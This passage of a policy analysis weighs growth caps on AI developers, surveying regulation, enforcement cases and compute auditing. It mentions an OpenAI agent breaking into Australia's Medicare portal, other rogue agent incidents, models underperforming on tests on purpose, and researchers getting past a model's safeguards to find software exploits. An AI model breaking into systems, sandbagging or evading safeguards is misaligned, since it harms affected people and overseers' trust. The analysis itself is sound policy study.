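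The AI Office soon used the mildest of those powers. It sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, as Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, as Nemko's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* points out. The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model under Article 93 yet.

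The procedure for contested cases is also new. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for proceedings against model providers. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes them as combining broad access to models with tightly structured rights of defence. A second draft covers proceedings about AI systems, the products that companies build on models. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supported the draft's rules on access to the case file but asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

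Those third parties may be essential, because an authority without resident examiners needs insiders to report breaches. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on their models. These channels may reveal a breach, but they can't show whether the developer has corrected it. Examiners would have to judge that before lifting a cap.

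### Fines without limits in California and New York

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same $1 million maximum for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for later ones. Neither law lists limits on a developer's operations among its penalties. New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so the office's staff will have colleagues who know how to write and enforce consent orders. The law doesn't give the office a bank supervisor's power to restrict a firm's business.

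Lawmakers in both states had considered going further. A California Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) says that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it contained a similar prohibition and fines ten times as high as those in the final law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed, while those that mostly codified what companies already did became law. A growth cap would be stricter than anything a state has yet enacted for these developers.

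### Proposals in Congress

None of the main federal proposals, as published or reported, would cap the size of a firm. They differ in whether they would let the government stop a model and in the penalties a developer would face for disobeying.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system until it met criteria set by a federal programme, according to PYMNTS. The Department of Energy would test the systems, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. This licensing scheme would apply to developers whether or not they had been careless.

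U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including the files needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency would then offer voluntary security guidance. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the developer would not need the government's approval and would not have to fix problems found in testing. A developer that released a model without giving access would have seven days after a notice to withdraw it and provide access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The government could easily check whether the developer had done both.

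Another bill from July, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the government more direct power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down "or otherwise limit" its model. Such limits might include freezing the number of users, but the grounds for the order would be an emergency, not misconduct. A developer that defied a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day.

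The FRONTIER Act, also from July, would require AI developers to publish information and report incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day. Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that developers would also have to share new models with the government before release. Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill shortly afterwards.

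Three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, have been negotiating an unpublished bill that may be the most likely to pass. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the government could block the release of certain models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, though the department would not necessarily have the staff to check it.

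### How far the daily fines would go

The table uses the invented firm from the economic model, with the same workload and minimum effort, to estimate roughly which of these daily fines are large enough to speed up remediation. It assumes one continuing violation, fined at the stated rate.

| Proposal | Daily fine | Fine per month ($m) | Months to finish remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, July 2026 | $100,000 (minimum) | 3 | 42 |
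| Schatz and Warner, September 2026 | $250,000 (maximum) | 8 | 34 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | $1 million (maximum) | 30 | 23 |
| Lieu and Moran, July 2026, for lacking a kill switch | $2 million (maximum) | 61 | 20 |

With a fine of $100,000 a day, the firm works no faster than with no daily fine. It finishes eight months sooner under the Schatz-Warner maximum and 19 months sooner under the FRONTIER Act's. Several simultaneous violations would increase the pressure on the firm under the two bills that count violations separately.

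None of these fines would do much to restrain growth. A year of Schatz-Warner fines for one violation would total about $91 million, less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

### Anthropic's proposal to halt new models

Of these proposals, *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, comes closest to a growth cap. One line lists, among the remedies a government agency might pursue, prohibiting a developer from deploying further covered models "until the developer corrects the violations". Like a bank order, this would apply to one named firm after a breach and end once the firm had corrected the violations.

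The framework lists four violations that could lead to this remedy:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not qualified or independent.
- The evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant remaining risk of catastrophe.

The first three are failures of process that a developer can correct, so they suit a remedy with a release condition. The fourth could arise without any misconduct.

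A ban on releasing new models would let a developer keep adding users to its existing models and building data centres. Unless the ban also covered internal deployment, the developer could use its new models for its own research. The penalty could still be severe, because leading developers replace their best models within months, and one that had to sell the same models for a year would probably lose many customers to competitors. An advantage over a limit on users is that existing customers could not get a more powerful model while the developer's safety processes were still faulty.

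Anthropic also suggests restraining the agency by requiring it to sue for a remedy rather than impose one, to treat all developers of equally capable models alike, and to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The last requirement would prevent the vagueness that critics disliked in the Wells Fargo order, but it would make the agency depend on outside evaluators. If they missed a danger that the government's own experts had found, the agency could not use this remedy.

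Anthropic has since drafted a bill based on the framework. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The government could act before any harm occurred, and these thresholds match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. In banking, too, the firm under an order usually pays for the outside review, but examiners then make their own assessment.

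### The critics' case

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the computing threshold in such proposals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 operations is about one hundredth of what leading models use, so the threshold could burden smaller developers with costs that large ones can easily absorb. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

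The objection is reasonable as a warning about fixed costs, but it only partly applies to Anthropic's June framework. The framework covers only developers that exceed the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so few small companies would qualify. The objection is even weaker against a growth cap, because the cap imposes no costs on a firm that breaks no rules.

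Other critics want more government control. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards, because technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" (ARI, 2026). In their letter, they called for mandatory independent audits but not for limits on a company's growth.

The two camps also disagree about state laws. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the transparency duties the draft would impose instead closely track those in the state laws. If Congress passed the draft, states probably couldn't add a cap on training compute to their penalties until the three years ended. Anthropic and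 ARI both oppose replacing state laws with weaker federal ones.

### A penalty for misconduct: Rite Aid

Regulators have used their existing powers while legislators debate new ones. The clearest penalty is the ban that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used AI but did not develop it. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed or accused innocent customers as a result, and that the company had also breached a 2010 data security order.

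Rite Aid settled, agreeing not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them. The company must test any similar system it uses later, and stop using it if it can't control the risks.

Unlike a growth cap, this ban had a fixed term that good conduct could not shorten, so it gave the company no incentive to improve its controls quickly. It also placed little burden on Rite Aid, which said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

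### Orders that came before the investigation ended: ChatGPT and Grok

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster against OpenAI. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Eleven days later, the authority announced an order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users.

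In mid-April the authority published a list of conditions. By April 30, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to add a stronger age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the order.

The authority let OpenAI restart once it had made the quick changes, and set later deadlines for the slow ones. These conditions were much clearer than those in Wells Fargo's order, but four weeks was too short to show whether the changes worked. The restriction led to quick corrections, but the authority took another 20 months to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over its earlier handling of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

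Some Italians evaded the restriction. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on the software site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools that hide a user's location rose over the same period. People could evade a national limit on users in the same way.

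In early January 2026, many users were making sexual images of real women and children with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and posting them on the social network X. Indonesia then blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines within the week. Malaysia's regulator had first sent warnings and judged the company's replies inadequate, so its block was partly a penalty for failing to correct a known fault.

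xAI restricted Grok's image editing within days. The Philippines restored access in under a week and Malaysia after 12 days, both citing new safeguards. Indonesia waited about three weeks and threatened to block Grok again if the abuse resumed. These countries had much less leverage over xAI than American or European regulators, yet they could act because a block needed only the cooperation of local internet providers. They could not have enforced a cap on xAI's total users or computers.

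Existing European law did not ban this kind of tool outright. The European Commission says new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026.

### A precaution without a breach: Anthropic's two models

The US government restricted Anthropic in June 2026 without accusing it of breaking any rule. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on its model Fable 5 that let people use the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. When the government learned of this, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, Roll Call reported.

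The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. The order's practical scope therefore depended more on the company's ability to identify its users than on the order's wording. The same problem would affect a cap that applied only to certain countries or types of customer.

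Anthropic withdrew the models on June 12 and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Two days before the withdrawal, Anthropic had proposed letting an agency restrict deployed models in extreme cases, with a fast route to judicial review. Export controls offer far less protection, because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rules on challenging an agency in court. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, Quartz reported, so a political motive was hard to rule out.

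A cap on user growth would not have helped here because, if the government was right about the danger, existing users could exploit the flawed safeguard as easily as new ones. The government needed a way to suspend access or to have the safeguard repaired.

| Restriction | Reason | Scope | Duration | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (US, 2023) | False matches and alleged breach of an earlier order | Facial recognition for security | Five years | None during the term; testing afterwards |
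| ChatGPT (Italy, 2023) | Data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law | Personal data of people in Italy | Four weeks | Published list of changes, some due later |
| Grok (three Asian countries, 2026) | Sexual images made without consent | All access within each country | Under one week to about three | New safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US, 2026) | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | 19 days | Commerce Department's decision |

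Each of these restrictions stopped an existing service or use completely rather than capping its growth. The three against developers ended within a month, partly because the companies could address the faults by changing software or a notice to users. Nobody has yet tried to make an AI developer reform its management, a reform that took Wells Fargo more than seven years. The developers were also under much more pressure than a cap would have created, since a suspended service loses all its customers in that market at once. A regulator can hardly keep up such pressure for years without destroying the business or angering its users, so suspension is a poor tool for slow reforms.

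### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules.

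That response suggests that the Australian government had few measures ready. In December 2025 it had decided to rely on existing laws instead of passing an AI act. Its privacy law allows large fines for serious breaches, but a fine would not have made OpenAI change how it tests and supervises its agents. Blocking ChatGPT nationally, as Indonesia had blocked Grok, would have punished millions of Australian users for an incident that did not involve them.

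The three-month delay looks more like misconduct than the break-in, at least if OpenAI knew about the break-in for most of that time. But a delay is a breach only if the law sets a deadline. California's 15-day deadline covers only critical safety incidents, mainly those involving deaths, injuries, stolen models, catastrophic harm or a model's dangerous deception of its developer. A break-in with minor effects might fall outside that definition. A government would need a broader reporting requirement before it could cap a developer's scale or deployment for concealing such incidents.

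A cap might have been a suitable remedy if OpenAI had failed to correct the underlying fault. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A regulator could have set a deadline for better controls and, if OpenAI missed it, limited how many agents the company ran with internet access. A cap on customers would not have addressed the danger, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

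### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

American regulators may be closer to having such a power than the bills in Congress suggest. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

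The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which usually does not let it fine a company for a first offence. It can order the company to change its conduct and fine it if it breaches the order. A company can also agree to terms that go well beyond stopping the offence, as Rite Aid did. The FTC could therefore ask a developer to accept a growth cap in a settlement without a new statute, just as the Federal Reserve relied on its general powers against Wells Fargo.

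The FTC has already proposed something similar for a technology company. In May 2023 it alleged that Facebook's parent, Meta, had breached the privacy order from its $5 billion settlement. The agency proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. The ban would have followed a repeated failure to comply. Meta contested the proposal in court.

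A developer that refused to settle could contest a cap too. Courts require the FTC's orders to be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. A cap on users might meet that test if a developer had misled customers about a safeguard and growth would expose more people to the fault. A cap on training compute would be harder to connect to consumer deception. The condition for lifting a cap would also need precise wording. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonably" designed security programme without defining the term. A court could object in the same way to a cap that lasted until a developer's safety work was "satisfactory", the word the Federal Reserve used in its order against Wells Fargo.

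## Whether compute, users and deployment can be measured and capped

A growth cap must be set on a quantity that the developer, the regulator and, if necessary, a court can all measure. AI developers have at least six such quantities. Capping each would limit something different, and a developer could obey any one of these caps while its models became more dangerous.

| Quantity | What a cap would limit | Who could count it | How risk could still grow |
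|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | The size of the largest new model | The developer, and any cloud provider that hosts the run | Better training methods; more work after initial training |
| Total compute held | All activities together | Chip makers, cloud providers, inspectors | More efficient methods; less safety work |
| Compute for capability research | How fast new models improve | Auditors with access to the developer's logs | Research under another label; AI doing more of the research |
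| Inference compute | How much work models do for customers and staff | Cloud providers roughly, auditors more exactly | Stronger models doing more with the same chips |
| Number of users | How many people or firms have access | The developer, and auditors of its account records | More agents per user; resale |
| Deployment scope | Who may use a model, where, and for what | Anyone for public use; only auditors for internal use | Heavier use, or a stronger model, within the permitted scope |

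### Training runs and rising efficiency

A limit on the size of a training run would be the easiest cap to write, because laws already contain thresholds for this. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The largest runs take months and occupy much of a developer's computing power, so they are hard to hide from the data centre's owner.

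A developer can make a much better model without a larger training run. Anthropic reportedly trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, a cap at that level would not have affected those models. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A cap on initial training alone would not limit these techniques.

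Developers also become more efficient, which means they need fewer operations to reach the same performance. If a regulator holds a training budget at C and efficiency multiplies by g each year, then after t years the budget does the work that

C × g^t

would have done at the start. With efficiency tripling each year, a constant budget does the work of nine times as much after two years.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Their data ended in 2023, and the rate may now be higher because AI does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's research sped up over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains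 much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more computing power. Under either estimate, a regulator should allow for efficiency gains well above threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Work a constant budget does after two years | Budget that would keep the work constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times the original | 25% of the original |
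| 3 times | 9 times | 11% |
| 5 times | 25 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 100 times | 1% |

A regulator could offset efficiency gains by lowering the compute ceiling each year, by two-thirds if efficiency triples. It would need to know how fast efficiency is improving, but developers treat that rate as a trade secret, and a capped developer would want to understate it. The regulator could instead limit performance directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, suggests scoring models on a common index that includes private tests. Developers might make their models underperform on purpose, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

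A constant compute budget does hold a developer back relative to its rivals. If a rival's compute quadruples every year and both firms' efficiency triples, then after two years the rival can do 144 times its original work, and the capped firm nine times. The capped firm's old models also become easier for others to match. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls this the "access effect", in which rising efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance.

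Lifting such a cap could also be dangerous. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying training runs without slowing the research behind them creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that the developer hasn't yet used. If a regulator limits only the size of runs for two years, and each year the developer's total compute quadruples and its efficiency triples, the first model after the cap could have 144 times the effective training compute of the last model before it, assuming the developer devotes the same share of its compute to each. This is another reason to raise a cap in several steps and test a new model at each one.

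### Total compute, and the records outside the company

A cap on all the compute a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips, would cover training, research and serving customers, so the regulator would not have to decide what each chip was for. The regulator would still need a common unit of measurement, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Spending is a poor substitute, since the same money buys more computing power as prices fall.

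The main advantage of measuring compute is that other companies keep records of it. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. He proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity and records each change of owner, with random audits. He also suggests that governments might refuse to let a company that breaks the rules accumulate many of the best chips, which comes close to a growth cap.

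Cloud providers are another independent source, because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer should divide its computing power, cites research showing that providers can also see whether a job is training or inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both involve training and running models.

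A cloud provider has a conflict of interest in reporting on a large customer, though, because a cap on that customer would cut its own sales. Google DeepMind's provider is its parent company. Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres and to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to a report on its share sale filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The more data centres Anthropic builds, the more a regulator would have to rely on its own inspectors and on chip makers' delivery records.

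An auditor would compare these outside records with the developer's logs. Suppose the records show that a developer holds the equivalent of one million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Over two weeks, those chips provide 336 million chip-hours. The logs account for 310 million, and the developer reports that 7% of its chips, or 23.5 million chip-hours, were idle. That leaves 2.5 million chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to about 7,400 chips running for the full two weeks. At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, that many chips would take 13 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. They couldn't quickly train a very large model, but they could support many smaller experiments.

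The auditor would also have to check that the idle chips were idle. Measuring electricity use might help, because a working chip draws more power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current (2026)* examines whether the current flowing into a chip can confirm that it is doing the work its owner declared. It also considers how stable the signal is over time, how often the monitor raises an alarm, and what happens when the reference data are incomplete or corrupt. False alarms would matter in practice because a large developer has so many chips that even a low error rate would produce them every day.

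### Auditing compute by its use

A cap on capability research would target the danger from stronger models more directly, but someone would have to sort the developer's work by purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) gives the most detailed method for doing this. Dean and Larsen want AI companies in general to publish how they use their compute. They don't propose this as a penalty, but a regulator could use the same accounts to enforce a cap on one firm.

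The developer would begin by logging every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would include the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the results were later used in training. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their conversations, so for these customers the log would record the amount of use but not the content.

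The developer would then convert hours on different chips into one unit. If a new chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500 H100 hours. The ratio can depend on the task, since a chip may be better at running models than at training them. A developer could lower its reported total by choosing a favourable ratio. Dean and Larsen would require it to publish the ratios it used.

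Next, people and AI systems would classify each job. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support that work. They concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. A cap on research would then become a cap on total compute. They reject that definition because they want to leave companies room for safety work and outside access.

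Finally, the developer would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would include an error estimate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A mislabelled project that used 5% of the compute outside capability research would have a 79% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. One that used 2% would have a 45% chance of appearing in a single report and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of six. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

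Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method would be unreliable under a real limit, because companies would have a strong reason to misreport. With stronger auditing, they estimate, the error could fall to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer limited to 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the order allows, but if it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%. Auditing would still leave some risks, and Dean and Larsen mention deceptive executives, staff conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and gradual drift towards whatever the rules leave uncounted. They want companies to report the figures in a document that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework that California requires.

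Developers would have to build most of their accounts of compute use from scratch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants to make public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covered one week, and Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labels. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company assesses in total, not by workload.

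An auditor must also be free to report what it finds. METR had unusually close access for its assessment of Anthropic and could share its main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding evidence from the public, but an auditor enforcing a cap would need the right to show the regulator all of it.

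Dean and Larsen's suggested limit is a percentage, so it would slow research without freezing it. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while customer use rises from 19% to 51%. In a version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a developer cuts research from 65% of its compute to 15%, and its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the original amount after about 13 months. A growth cap would instead fix the amount of research compute, so the permitted share would shrink as the company's total compute grew.

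Even a fixed amount would not stop progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. If AI increased research labour tenfold while a regulator froze research compute, progress would still be about 3.5 times as fast as before. AI researchers need chips too, and Dean and Larsen would count those chips towards the limit. But as models become cheaper to run, the same allowance would support more of them.

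### Users, agents and inference

User counts are a poor measure of AI use. BaFin could count N26's sign-ups because a bank has to identify its customers, whereas some AI services require little more than an email address. One person can hold several accounts, and one account can run many agents. *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article, claims that the same user can need 10 to 100 times as much compute after switching from a chatbot to agents. If a tenth of a developer's users switched and each then needed 50 times as much, total compute use would rise almost sixfold with no new users.

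Resale makes users harder to count. A software company can buy access to a model and build it into a product with ten million users, yet the developer may see only one customer. A cap on direct customers would push growth towards resellers. The order could instead count everyone who uses the model through any product. Because the order would bind only the developer, the developer would have to write reporting duties into its contracts and cut off resellers that didn't comply.

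A regulator could limit inference compute or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of counting users. AI developers already meter tokens to charge for them. *The Compute Crunch* puts OpenAI's sales to software developers at about 6 billion tokens a minute, rising to 15 billion about five months later. A token limit would have covered that growth, including growth from agents and resellers, but it would not account for a more capable model that needs only a tenth as many tokens to find a security flaw.

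A limit on inference would also have to specify whose inference it covers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that a developer uses to train its next model, which could become a way for AI to improve itself. An order limiting only inference for customers would leave out this internal use. Limiting all inference would also restrict the programs that check customers' requests for misuse. Dean and Larsen list those programs separately, and an order could exempt them.

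### Deployment scope and published weights

If an order bars a developer from offering a model to the public, an inspector can easily check compliance by opening an account and trying to use the model. A limit by country or type of customer is harder to check. Anthropic had to suspend two models because it could not identify foreign users. An order would also need to name the model and its permitted tools, or the developer could upgrade both without changing who had access.

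Only people with access to a developer's internal systems can check how it uses models in its own research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting developers use a model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judged a limit on research compute to be about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They would ideally combine the two, since the compute limit slows research immediately while the delay has more effect later.

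None of these limits works on a model once the developer has published its weights or someone has stolen them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or modify the model without the developer's help. The developer can't count those users, turn them away or delete their copies. A regulator can still order the developer to remove the official download of published weights, but people would keep the copies they already had.

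A developer that has reached its cap on users could get around it by publishing the model's weights and letting other companies serve everyone else. It would lose some revenue but keep its influence, and the cap would no longer limit how many people are exposed to the model's faults. An order that caps users should therefore also forbid the developer from publishing the weights of the models it covers. If a developer has already published the weights of its best model, the regulator can restrict only its future models.

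The *Inference Scaling* report gives one reason why published weights may matter less in future. If models need much more computing power during use to perform at their best, a person with a free copy but few chips will get weaker results. This limit would not stop a government or a large company, and it would help little where ordinary performance was already dangerous.

### Where the chips go when one use is capped

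A developer that can't use its chips for one purpose will use them for another. Gan reports that Anthropic's demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so its researchers or customers would soon use any spare chips. The exception is equipment built for one task, which the company warns in its filing may not suit its later needs.

The table shows an invented developer with 100 units of compute, divided roughly as in Dean and Larsen's example. Six months later its compute would have doubled, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute grew in the year to mid-2026. Each cap holds one quantity at its original level. In the columns for the customer and research caps, the developer divides the freed chips among its other active uses in their original proportions. In the last column, it starts using some idle chips and halves its safety research.

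| Use of compute | At the start | No cap | Customer use capped | Capability research capped | Total capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 65 | 130 | 153 | 65 | 68 |
| Customers, including misuse checks | 24 | 48 | 24 | 104 | 26 |
| Safety research | 4 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| Idle | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The cap on customers gives capability research 18% more compute than it would have without one. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so research would go about 8% faster. A regulator that capped users because a developer's safety processes were weak would therefore make the developer's next model arrive sooner. The effect might later reverse, because lost revenue would leave the developer less money for chips. But Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so the chips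 would keep arriving for some time.

The cap on research has the opposite effect. Research goes about 29% slower than it would with no cap, and customers get more than twice as much computing power. This cap suits cases where the main concern is the developer's future models. It would be a mistake if the fault lay in the product customers already use, because the developer would have a strong incentive to sell more of it.

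The total cap prevents both shifts but gives the developer a reason to cut safety research, which earns no revenue and does less than other research to keep the developer ahead of its rivals. Whether a developer would cut it first is uncertain. Even abolishing all four units would give capability research only 6% more compute, and Anthropic said in its filing that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. A regulator could remove the temptation by setting a minimum for safety research.

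To enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research, an auditor would have to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would avoid this by requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they report as safety research. A developer that reported capability research as safety research would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. But developers might keep their most advanced methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute and raise it to 25% if the system worked.

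Gan's model gives some guidance on whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. It compares how much each source reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service that customers lose. In the main version, capability research is the better source by this measure once it uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to everything else. This suggests cutting research, but the 73% includes free users and other internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

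If a regulator capped both customer use and capability research, the developer in the example would have 111 units left over. It could use them for safety research or leave them idle, but it would probably prefer to rent them to another company. If that company were a rival developer, the chips would go back into capability research there. A cap on both uses would therefore need a rule on subletting, and the regulator would need records from whoever rented the chips.

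## What carries over from banks to AI developers

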